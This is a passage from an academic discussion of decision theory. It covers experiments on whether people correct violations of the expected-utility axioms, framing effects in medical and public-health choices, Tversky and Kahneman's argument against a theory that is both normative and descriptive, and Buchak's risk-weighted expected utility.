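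Changing a choice is ambiguous too. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 24 per cent. The study also included the opposite rule, which nobody defends. Under that rule, someone who prefers P to Q should choose the mixture with Q over the mixture with P whenever both are mixed with the same third lottery. Participants who had adopted this rule also changed conflicting choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, and dropped it in 22 per cent. Some of the changes towards independence may therefore reflect a willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

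The online participants also took a reasoning test. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence axiom (36 against 17 per cent), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 against 30 per cent). If people revised their choices because they understood the axiom, the better reasoners would probably favour it more, though Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that the correlation is hard to interpret. One participant said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to fit the rule. Someone like this uses the axiom to decide where they had no firm preference, so it is not clear that their first choice was a mistake.

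### Which violations do people take back?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, comparing how often people revised their choices to fit each axiom and to fit its opposite. They also kept people with many violations from counting more than others. People clearly favoured the axiom over its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new experiment with 451 Americans confirmed the original results for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller.

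Some of their negative results are stronger than others. They found no evidence that people regard violations of consistency as mistakes, even though people corrected 79 per cent of those violations. Only seven conflicts with the opposite rule were available for comparison, too few to reveal much. For independence, the online study had 471 conflicts with the axiom and 216 with its opposite, so the lack of any difference is more informative.

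Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the pattern. In this experiment, independence, branch independence and dominance all involved mixtures of lotteries, and people may not recognise that they have broken such a rule even after an explanation. If so, the low rate of correction for independence is weak evidence about whether people would accept the axiom if they understood it.

### Breaking an axiom on purpose

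Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider only if they had adopted an axiom and then broken it. They never counted people who rejected the axiom from the start and broke it deliberately. Presenting the axioms alongside absurd opposites may also have made the axioms look better than they would have alone.

Herweg and colleagues changed both features in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They presented four axioms without opposites, called them "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let all 237 participants revisit all the relevant choices. They also showed what each option would pay on each numbered draw, so that people could see what they might regret. One pair of lotteries looked like this:

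| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery dominates the second because both offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. Yet the first lottery may pay nothing when the second would have paid €30, and someone might accept the second's slightly worse odds to avoid that.

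Without the absurd alternatives, fewer people adopted the axioms: 83 per cent adopted dominance, 68 per cent transitivity, 54 per cent consistency and 40 per cent branch independence. Consistency here meant treating two lotteries alike if they offer the same amounts with the same probabilities. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the axiom at the end, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the axiom. Of the violations that fitted either definition, 70 per cent were intentional. The share was 45 per cent for dominance, about 75 per cent for transitivity and consistency, and 91 per cent for branch independence.

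"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck observe that a person who agrees with a rule but expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice. Such a person could break the axiom without noticing or caring and leave everything unchanged, which Herweg and colleagues would count as an intentional violation. In 90 per cent of all cases, people did not change their minds about the axiom between the first stage and the last. People changed their view of the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional violations but only 3 per cent of the mistakes, which is some evidence of real reflection.

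Much of the disagreement between the two experiments arises because they counted different people. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had adopted the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell to 13 per cent for dominance, 43 per cent for transitivity, 45 per cent for consistency and 63 per cent for branch independence. This restriction favours the axioms because it excludes the people most firmly opposed to them. Without it, the count includes people who may have declined an axiom only because they like to choose for themselves.

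How the lotteries were displayed mattered most for dominance. More than half of the 237 participants violated dominance at least once, but none of another 112 did when each lottery's payoffs were listed in ascending order with their probabilities. For the other three axioms, most clear violations were intentional in this simpler display too.

### Are the choices simply too difficult?

Some economists think that people show the patterns of prospect theory mainly because gambles are hard to value. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Ryan Oprea (2024) tried to separate this difficulty from the effect of risk. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $20 each and the rest are empty. A lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random. Its riskless "mirror" pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2 for certain. Attitudes to risk cannot affect the value of the mirror, and anyone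 who does the sum should value it at $2.

Oprea's participants nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They tended to overvalue mirrors when few boxes contained money and undervalue them when most did. Oprea concluded that much apparent probability weighting comes from the difficulty of combining the amounts, and is therefore a mistake.

Uri Simonsohn, George Wu and others replied that many participants had misunderstood the task and may have treated the mirrors as lotteries. They argued that among participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly, the pattern largely disappeared for mirrors but remained for lotteries. Oprea has defended the original interpretation. The dispute matters for advice because if someone mistakes a certain $2 for a gamble, correcting that error does little to show how they should value a real gamble.

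In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied the difficulty of valuing gambles by asking people how sure they were of their own valuations. Those who were less sure gave valuations that varied less with the probability of winning. This would flatten the middle of the weighting function, as we would expect if people who cannot work out what a gamble is worth to them settle on a middling answer.

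Some violations probably occur because the choices are hard to work out. That would explain why dominance violations vanished in the simpler display, and why people in Osnabrück gave up the violation that nobody defends. It explains Allais's choices less well. Many people still made those choices even with tickets that made the common part of the two options plain and Savage's argument for why it should not matter. Others adopted them only after reading an argument. Both groups could still be wrong, but they would have misjudged a reason, not merely failed to do the arithmetic.

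### A restatement is also a frame

All these experiments restate a problem to help people see it clearly, but a restatement can change what people prefer. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1986 with the $30 and $45 prizes they used to test regret theory. When people chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, 42 per cent chose the $30. In a two-stage version, like Raiffa's decision tree, people had a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45, and had to decide in advance. The overall chances of winning each prize were the same, but 74 per cent chose the $30.

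Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudo-certainty effect. People set aside the first stage because it is the same for both options, and then treat the $30 as certain although they will probably not reach the second stage. The 1992 formulas predict the reversal. In the one-stage version, the $45 option has a value of about 7.4 and the $30 option 5.8. If people consider only the second stage, the $45 option has a value of 17.3 and the $30 option 19.9.

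The effect extends beyond students and choices about money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 physicians to choose between treatments for a 40-year-old man with a tumour. A moderate treatment guaranteed a normal life with an expected 18 more years, while a radical one offered an 80 per cent chance of 30 years and a 20 per cent chance of imminent death. Of the physicians, 65 per cent chose the moderate treatment. When both chances of survival were a quarter as large, only 32 per cent chose it. The figure rose to 68 per cent when the physicians read that the tumour had a 25 per cent chance of being treatable and that, if it was, the treatments would work as in the first case.

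Raiffa hoped that his tree would persuade people to choose the smaller prize even when it was unlikely. But the two-stage wording alone raised the share choosing $30 by 32 percentage points, equivalent to more than half of the people who had preferred the $45. Nobody had argued with them or pointed out an inconsistency. In Osnabrück, 53 per cent of the people who read Savage's argument came to accept the axiom. The comparison is rough because the problems differed, but a change in wording can move about as many people as an argument can.

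An adviser could also use the independence axiom to push people the other way. The adviser could start with the one-stage version, in which most people choose the chance of $45, and point out that someone who prefers this option should also give up a certain $30 for an 80 per cent chance of $45. This argument is as valid as Raiffa's, and a client who accepts it becomes equally consistent but adopts the opposite policy.

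When one option dominates another, a clear restatement of the problem reveals that it is better, and no one who sees this wants the other. Neither version of the $30 problem is clearer in this way. The one-stage version hides the fact that the choice matters only if the player survives the first draw, while the two-stage version makes it easy to forget that the $30 is uncertain.

Seeing both versions of a problem side by side does not always lead people to resolve their inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman discussed with respondents two public-health problems that described the same results, one as lives saved and the other as lives lost. Many respondents wanted to stay cautious in the lives-saved version and take the risk in the lives-lost version, but they also wanted their answers to agree. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a visual illusion, which can persist after the viewer knows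 the truth. Bell and colleagues describe a similar result for a choice between two lung cancer treatments, with outcomes presented as either survival rates or death rates. When people saw that their answers conflicted, most were inclined to change one but did not know which.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked participants to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them which choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck explain that participants saw the same decision in different forms and were not told the underlying axiom. According to Herweg and colleagues, people on average revised their choices between simple and compound lotteries towards what independence implies. This procedure puts less pressure on people than an argument does, and it comes close to what a careful adviser might do. But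 making the same choice in both forms shows only that people have become consistent. An adviser also needs to know whether they would have settled on that choice if they had started from the other form.

### How to tell correction from persuasion

One could test this by starting half of the participants with the one-stage version and half with the two-stage version. Everyone would then see the other version, along with the best argument for choosing the $30 both times and the best argument for choosing the $45 both times. If the two halves ended up making the same choices in the same proportions, their final answers would not depend on which version they saw first. If each half mostly kept its first answer and adjusted the second to match, the starting frame would have determined the result.

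Another useful comparison is how often people revise their choices to fit the opposite of an axiom, a rule nobody defends. If people revise because they understand the axiom, they should do so more often for the axiom than for its opposite. They did for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not for the independence axiom in the larger online study.

A correction should also last. Someone who understands why the common part of two options is irrelevant should still ignore it a month later, in a problem about insurance or medicine that is not labelled as a test of the axiom. Raiffa suspected that his own students would relapse in this situation. Nielsen and Rehbeck, Humphrey and Kruse, and Herweg and colleagues all asked for revisions within a single session, so we cannot tell from their results whether people had learned something or only accepted a suggestion.

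An experimenter should also test people who refuse to revise their choices, perhaps by asking them to explain the argument for the axiom in their own words and apply it to a new example before deciding whether to accept it. Those who cannot do this may still be confused. But if someone can, and then makes Allais's choices again whichever version comes first, further explanation is unlikely to change that preference. By Gilboa's standard, that person's choices are rational even though no expected utility function fits them.

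## Tversky and Kahneman's argument that no theory can be both normative and descriptive

In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman argued that the "dream" of a theory that is both a standard of rational choice and a description of what people do "appears unrealizable". A theorist might think that someone who understands the independence axiom and still makes Allais's choices may have a defensible attitude to risk. The theorist could then drop the axiom, and the weaker theory might serve both purposes. Tversky and Kahneman argued that no such repair can succeed, because people also break principles that every standard of rational choice has to keep.

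Their argument has three premises:

1. An adequate normative theory must require dominance and invariance.
2. People violate both principles, too regularly for the violations to be random error.
3. An adequate descriptive theory must account for regular patterns of choice.

A single theory that met all these demands would have to forbid choices that it also predicts.

### Four principles in order of appeal

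Tversky and Kahneman traced expected utility theory to four principles and ranked them by how hard they are to reject. The easiest to reject is cancellation, their name for the idea behind the independence axiom. It requires people to ignore any state of the world in which their options have the same result, because only one state will occur and they can compare the options in each state separately. Transitivity is the next easiest to reject. The money pump argument supports it, but it becomes doubtful if an option's worth depends on what the person turns down, as in regret theory.

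Dominance ranks higher. It requires a person to choose an option that is better in some state and at least as good in all the others. Invariance ranks highest. It requires a person to make the same choice under two descriptions that they would, on reflection, regard as describing the same problem, even if they don't stop to reflect. Theorists rarely list invariance among their axioms because their notation already assumes it. Their formulas take only outcomes and probabilities as inputs, so the wording cannot affect the result.

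The order matters because theorists had responded to conflicting evidence by giving up the lower principles. Allais, Machina and Quiggin gave up cancellation, while Bell, Loomes and Sugden gave up transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman thought this strategy could not extend to dominance and invariance. A theory is of little use as a normative standard if it allows people to knowingly take the worse of two options, or to change their choice when someone rewords the question.

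### Choosing the worse option

One of Tversky and Kahneman's two demonstrations about dominance uses the pair of decisions that Harvey later tried to explain in terms of pride and embarrassment. In it, 73 per cent of students combined the sure $240 with the losing gamble, and only 3 per cent picked the combination that was $10 better. They report that people are very surprised to learn what their two reasonable-looking choices add up to, and that a smaller version with real payoffs gave the same pattern. When the economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real stakes in 2009, only 28 per cent chose a dominated combination.

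Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that anyone who makes such decisions one at a time will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple choices, unless their utility function for money is linear or exponential. These are also the only two kinds of function that can rank gambles the same way when the reference point moves.

The other demonstration uses lotteries in which the player draws a marble from a box. 88 people chose between lotteries A and B, and another 124 chose between C and D.

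| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

Lottery B is at least as good as lottery A for every colour of marble, and all 88 people chose it. C is A with the blue and yellow marbles merged, and D is B with the red and green marbles merged, so D is better than C for the same reason. But 58 per cent chose C, even though one participant in ten would play the chosen lottery for real money. C looks attractive because it has two ways to win and one to lose, while D has one way to win and two to lose.

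Herweg and colleagues found that some people take a dominated lottery on purpose, to avoid regret when both lotteries depend on the same draw. That reason doesn't apply here because the marbles for C and D come from different boxes, so the green marble that wins $30 in one has no connection with the green marble that loses $10 in the other.

From the late 1990s the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found the same result with other gambles. He offered people a choice between a 90 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 5 per cent chance of $12, and an 85 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and a 10 per cent chance of $12. The first option dominates the second, yet about 70 per cent of students chose the second. When Birnbaum split the outcomes so that the options could be compared line by line, few people chose the second.

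Tversky and Kahneman drew an analogy with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. When a frame is drawn around both lines, people can see which one sticks out and infer the right answer, though the shorter line still looks longer without the frame. In the same way, people obey dominance when they can see it, but often violate it when they don't notice that one option dominates the other.

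### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known evidence that people violate invariance is a problem about an unusual disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman told 152 people that one programme would save 200 of them, and that another offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the sure programme. They told another 155 people that 400 would die under one programme, and that the other offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of the second group chose the sure programme.

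If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. Expected utility theory permits either choice, depending on how a person values the second hundred lives compared with the first, but the share choosing the sure programme should be the same in both groups. If the groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen the sure programme in one version and rejected it in the other.

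An S-shaped value function produces the reversal. With the 1992 exponent for money and unweighted probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and the gamble 93, so the function favors the certain option. When the outcomes are treated as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −195 and the gamble −186, so it favors the gamble. Loss aversion then multiplies both losses by the same factor, which doesn't change their order.

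The effect has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues tested the disease problem in 36 samples and found the effect at about half its original size. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, describes a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger of 230 effect sizes from 136 research reports, which supported framing effects overall. But Kühberger found the experiments too varied to speak of a single framing effect. They differ, for instance, in whether they offer a sure option and in whether they change a label or redescribe the whole task.

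Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read each treatment's survival rates, and others read its mortality rates.

| Of 100 patients | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
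|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive (10 dead) | 68 alive (32 dead) | 34 alive (66 dead) |
| Radiation | 100 alive (0 dead) | 77 alive (23 dead) | 22 alive (78 dead) |

In all three groups, surgery was more attractive when the figures described survival. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18 per cent preferred radiation when given survival figures and 44 per cent when given mortality figures. They add that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Other accounts of the study give 25 and 42 per cent. The experiment also varied whether respondents knew which treatment was which and whether they saw life expectancies, so the two pairs of percentages probably cover different parts of it.

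In the choice between surgery and radiation, people favour surgery, which carries the immediate risk, when they read about survival, whereas in the disease problem they favour the gamble when they read about deaths. Diminishing sensitivity can explain both. Suppose that the value curve for money also applies to numbers of people. In the survival version, radiation's short-term advantage of 100 survivors over 90 is worth about 5 units of value, less than the 7 units for surgery's five-year advantage of 34 survivors over 22. In the mortality version, radiation's advantage of no deaths over 10 is worth 7.6 units, more than the 6.3 units for surgery's advantage of 66 deaths over 78. Describing the outcomes as deaths therefore shifts the balance towards radiation. The one-year figures favour radiation in both versions, though by slightly more when they describe deaths.

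### Do the two descriptions mean the same thing?

Invariance applies only to descriptions of the same problem, and people may not read two descriptions as the same problem. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, began by replicating the cancer result with 150 students in Milan. Surgery was chosen by 81 per cent of those who saw survival figures but only 20 per cent of those who saw mortality figures. The framing also swayed students of medicine and statistics. But several students who saw the mortality figures complained about the arithmetic, because they had added 10, 32 and 66 deaths from surgery and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

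A listener normally expects each new number to give new information. "90 survive, 68 survive, 34 survive" can only describe a shrinking group, but "10 die, 32 die, 66 die" can sound like three separate sets of deaths. Someone who adds up the deaths gets 108 for surgery and 101 for radiation, which makes radiation look better even in the long run.

Macchi and Zulato therefore reworded the mortality figures for another group of students, to say that 10 patients die during surgery, 22 more by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth. They also stated more plainly that the patients who survived to each later point were among those who had survived to the earlier ones. With the new wording, 73 per cent of students chose surgery in the survival version and 71 per cent in the mortality version. With the old wording, 64 per cent chose it in the survival version and 22 per cent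 in the mortality version.

In a third study, they gave 430 people only mortality figures. Of those who saw the original wording, 52 per cent thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 per cent of those who saw either of two clearer wordings. Nearly half of the people who chose radiation after reading the original wording said they did so because of its long-term results, which are worse than those of surgery.

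Misreading clearly accounts for much of the effect in Milan, though perhaps not for all of it elsewhere. Only 45 people saw each reworded version, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points, which is more than the 17 points Macchi and Zulato give for the original 1982 study. The American results also look less like the product of bad arithmetic, since most people there still preferred surgery after reading the mortality figures.

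Other studies of the cancer problem and similar cases have had mixed results. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments on the wording of medical information, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they saw survival figures. In *The Effects of Framing on Decision Making*, Stoner (2007) gave the cancer problem to 108 adults over 60. Those who decided alone showed the framing effect with life expectancies but not with the numbers who live or die, while those who decided together showed the reverse.

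The disease problem raises a similar question, because neither version states every outcome. In the first version, the sure programme saves 200 people, and the reader has to work out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that most readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. For such a reader, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect vanished. But in 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin taught people what the missing parts of such problems meant, and quizzed them to check that they understood. The effect remained strong, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

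Some psychologists accept that wording changes choices but think the value function plays no part in this. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes accounts in which people compare the outcomes stated in each option. In the lives-saved version, only the gamble is described as possibly saving nobody, so the sure programme sounds better. In the lives-lost version, only the gamble is described as possibly leading to no deaths, so the gamble sounds better. If these accounts are right, prospect theory explains the disease problem badly, but people still violate invariance.

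Even when people misread the tables, invariance still fails as a description of their behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman defined a violation of invariance by what people would think on reflection, and a person who had added up the deaths wrongly would presumably agree, once corrected, that both tables describe the same treatments. A theory that predicts real choices must still allow for misreading. The Milan experiments suggest that clearer writing can remove some framing effects, but this matters more to doctors than to Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 argument.

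### Would people do better with more at stake?

Economists often reply that such mistakes disappear when the decision matters, when people have had practice, or when errors lose people money in markets. Tversky and Kahneman thought these claims need evidence in each case. Money makes people pay attention, but this does little to help someone who misperceives the problem. Practice works best when feedback is quick and clear, but managers and politicians often wait years for results and never find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.

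Markets do not always correct people either. Racetrack bettors underestimate a favourite's chance of coming second or third by enough for others to profit from betting differently. That is an error about probability, so it is only indirect evidence about framing. In a closer case, credit-card companies reportedly insisted that shops describe any difference between cash and card prices as a cash discount, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

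There is less evidence from decisions about people's own health. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They found no significant link between how the physicians framed the outcomes and which treatment was chosen, but the physicians tended to frame the outcomes in similar ways, which would have made a link hard to detect. The study is a reason to be careful about applying questionnaire results to the clinic, though it provides little evidence that patients are unaffected by wording.

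### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

Some philosophers reject the first premise, at least as it applies to invariance. MacLean, who used the example of Russian roulette to object to Raiffa's redescriptions, holds that some frames are defensible because they bring out differences that people may care about even when the probabilities and prizes are the same.

This kind of defence limits what counts as the same problem without giving up invariance. If a person still thinks on reflection that two descriptions differ in something important, the principle does not require the same choice. A fairness survey that Tversky and Kahneman cite shows how hard it can be to judge whether two descriptions differ in this way. In a town with high unemployment and no inflation, 62 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a company to cut wages by 7 per cent. With inflation at 12 per cent, only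 22 per cent thought it unfair to raise wages by 5 per cent, although real wages fall by about 6 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman treat the difference as money illusion. Yet a worker with a fixed mortgage is better off in the second case, because the payments take a smaller share of a higher wage. Some respondents may have had that in mind, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

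The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends people who value an act differently under two descriptions even though they know that both describe the same act. Shakespeare's Macbeth prefers doing his duty as a subject to murdering the king, and prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. He knows that he can take the throne only by murdering the king. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational because each description presents a real reason, loyalty or ambition, and a person who drops either description overlooks something that matters.

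Bermúdez is right that a good decision may require looking at an act under several descriptions. But Macbeth must still either kill the king or not, and having opposite preferences under two descriptions doesn't settle which he should do. One could instead say that he sees a single outcome with good and bad features and hasn't yet decided how to rank it. This interpretation explains his difficulty just as well and keeps invariance. It implies that he lacks a complete ranking, but many philosophers already doubt that rationality requires one.

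The defence does not extend to the disease problem. Bermúdez himself distinguishes cases like Macbeth's from that problem, where he thinks the wording merely prompts caution or risk-taking. Any reason for choosing the sure programme when it is described as "Two hundred will be saved" still applies when it is described as "400 will die".

Tversky and Kahneman recount an example from the economist Thomas Schelling that shows why it is hard to give up invariance in public policy. Schelling asked students about a tax system that treats the childless family as the baseline and gives an exemption to families with children. The students rejected a larger exemption for the rich than for the poor. Schelling then described a system that treats the family with two children as the baseline and charges the childless extra. The students wanted the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless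 poor.

At each income, the exemption and the premium are the same amount, the difference in tax between a family with children and a childless one. If the exemption may not be larger for the rich than for the poor, the premium may not be larger either. No tax table can therefore satisfy the students, who reject a larger exemption for the rich but want the childless rich to pay a larger premium. A normative theory that endorsed each answer in its own frame would be useless to anyone writing the table.

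### How much rests on invariance alone?

Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, complicates the argument because it satisfies dominance once a person has framed the options. If that theory describes people correctly, dominance is no longer a separate premise in the 1986 argument. The students who chose both the sure $240 and the losing gamble violated dominance only because they framed the two decisions separately. When the options are combined, the theory predicts that people will choose the better one, and they do.

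The marble lotteries are harder to explain this way. With the 1992 value function and a separate weight for each outcome, as in the 1979 approach, C is worth about 3.2 and D about 2.3, which matches the majority's mistaken choice of C. The same method gives A 2.7 and B 3.5, so it also predicts the right choice in the version with five colours. The cumulative weights give C 2.4 and D 2.6, so they predict that people will choose D, but most chose C.

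People who choose C may have framed the lotteries in some simplified way, perhaps by counting the ways to win. A defender of the cumulative theory could offer this explanation, but the theory contains no rule that would have predicted such framing. C is also worse than D within a single description, as is the popular option in Birnbaum's problem. These choices would count against any theory meant to be both normative and descriptive, even if the "lives saved" and "lives lost" descriptions turned out to differ in meaning in every case.

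People's choices violate both dominance and invariance, but cumulative prospect theory predicts violations only of invariance. Violations of invariance are still enough to support the argument. A theory that assigns one value to each list of outcomes and probabilities must give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, whatever formula it uses, yet people choose differently in the two versions.

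Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways people might have avoided framing effects. They might translate every problem into a standard form before choosing, much as the visual system makes a white circle look round and white from an angle in dim light. Or they might value money and probabilities in direct proportion, so that how the amounts were divided would not matter. People do neither reliably. An adviser could impose a standard form, for example by always counting survivors, but that would not show whether to be cautious or daring. The adviser would arrive at the cautious answer to the disease problem only because they had chosen to count survivors instead of deaths.

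### Separate theories, used together

The third premise depends on how much a descriptive theory has to cover. Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally follow the axioms, including cancellation in two-stage problems, when it is easy to see how they apply. A theory limited to such problems might be both a good standard and a fair description. But it would need a rule for recognising an easy case in advance, and it would omit many decisions people want help with.

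Tversky and Kahneman concluded that normative and descriptive analysis should be separate enterprises, but people can still use both on the same decision. A government that wanted the public's view on Schelling's tax could use a descriptive theory to predict how each wording would affect the answers, and the normative principle of invariance to establish that the answers must be reconciled before anyone drafts the law. A doctor explaining the two cancer treatments is in a similar position. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures were more likely to favour surgery than those who saw mortality figures alone. Giving both sets of figures is fairer than giving one, but the doctor would still need to ask how the patient weighs the immediate risk of surgery against a better chance of living five years.

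## Weighted probabilities as a standard of rational choice

If Tversky and Kahneman are right, prospect theory as a whole cannot be a standard of rational choice. One part, rank-dependent weighting, might qualify, because it respects dominance and does not depend on how a problem is worded. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that a rational person may weight probabilities by the rank of their outcomes, and that maximising expected utility is only one of the permissible policies.

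### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes three attitudes that combine to form a preference. Utilities measure how much a person values each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely the person thinks it is. The third, the person's attitude to risk, is how much weight they give to an option's worse outcomes relative to its better ones. Expected utility theory includes only the first two.

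Buchak's formula combines outcomes as cumulative prospect theory combines gains. It ranks them from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ) and weights each improvement by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the total is the expected utility. Unlike cumulative prospect theory, Buchak's theory has no reference point and no separate function for losses.

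Her standard example is an imaginary woman called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Suppose a fair coin gives Rhoda an outcome with a utility of 100 or one with a utility of 0. The bet is worth

0 + r(0.5) × (100 − 0) = 0.25 × 100 = 25,

although its expected utility is 50. She would therefore swap the bet for any certain outcome with a utility above 25.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, r(p) expresses how much a person cares about benefits that arise only in the best p-portion of cases. Rhoda's function is convex, so she gives proportionally less weight to benefits that arise in fewer cases. The encyclopedia compares this to sharing goods among one's possible future selves, with Rhoda favouring those who do badly. The utilities already account for diminishing marginal utility, so that does not explain her caution. Her caution also differs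 from the risk attitude that Dyer and Sarin measured, which changed the utility of each outcome separately and so left the independence axiom intact.

Rhoda's weights can produce Allais's choices. If her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, a certain million is worth 1 to her. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she takes the million. But a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so she takes the chance of the bigger prize. Her weights don't produce this pattern for all amounts. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, she would choose the 2,400 option both times if her utility were proportional to money. A milder function, r(p) = p¹·³, gives both majority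 choices, though narrowly.

### Do the parts of a gamble interact?

Savage ignored tickets with the same prize under either option. Only one ticket will be drawn, so one prize cannot spoil or improve another as two foods on a plate might. Buchak answers that a person chooses the whole gamble as a means to their ends, and may reasonably care about features of the whole, including its lowest possible result and the spread of its results. In Allais's first problem, a 1 per cent chance of nothing removes a guarantee, while in the second neither option offers one.

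Buchak concludes that each outcome and each complete gamble has a fixed value, but that a part of a gamble does not. She adds that calling this inconsistent would beg the question, since the two sides disagree about whether the parts have stable values. That is fair, but her starting point also begs the question, because someone who thinks that only the outcomes matter will not grant that their spread matters.

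Buchak's conclusion is easier to defend because it permits caution without requiring it, so Rhoda need not persuade anyone else to be cautious. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, also appeals to what people say about their choices, citing a 1968 study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people which of two prepared arguments was more logical. One followed Savage. The other favoured the safe option when there was one, and the larger prize when both options would probably pay nothing. In one experiment 80 per cent picked the second argument, and in another, which described the alternatives less numerically, about 50 per cent did. In each experiment, only about 40 per cent had made Allais's choices. So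 the second argument appeals to many people who do not act on it, but its support depends considerably on how the alternatives are presented.

People can also make Allais's choices for reasons that Buchak would not defend. The philosopher James Joyce suggested that the guaranteed million becomes a reference point, so that winning nothing feels like a loss in the first problem only. Buchak agrees that such shifts are irrational and that they may explain some people's choices. Her best evidence on this is a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes, in which 14 of 38 people showed Allais's pattern. Seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Two cited something like rank-dependent weighting, two cited a shifting reference point and three cited a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which reason is more common, but an adviser would need to know which one a client had.

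### Choosing one step at a time

The most common objection to Buchak's theory concerns plans. Number Allais's tickets from 1 to 100, so that the gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Rhoda prefers the certain million. Now let her find out, free of charge and before she chooses, whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is not, both options pay $1 million. If it is, she must choose between a certain million, worth 1, and ten chances in eleven of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65. She would gamble. Looking therefore leads her to the original gamble, which she currently thinks is worse than the million. She has three ways to respond:

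- She can look, intending to take the million whatever she learns, and then gamble after all. Decision theorists call this naive choice, and it breaks her plan.
- She can foresee that she would gamble and refuse to look (sophisticated choice).
- She can look and take the million anyway (resolute choice). She then treats the sequence as a single choice made at the start, and ignores the way the decision tree divides it.

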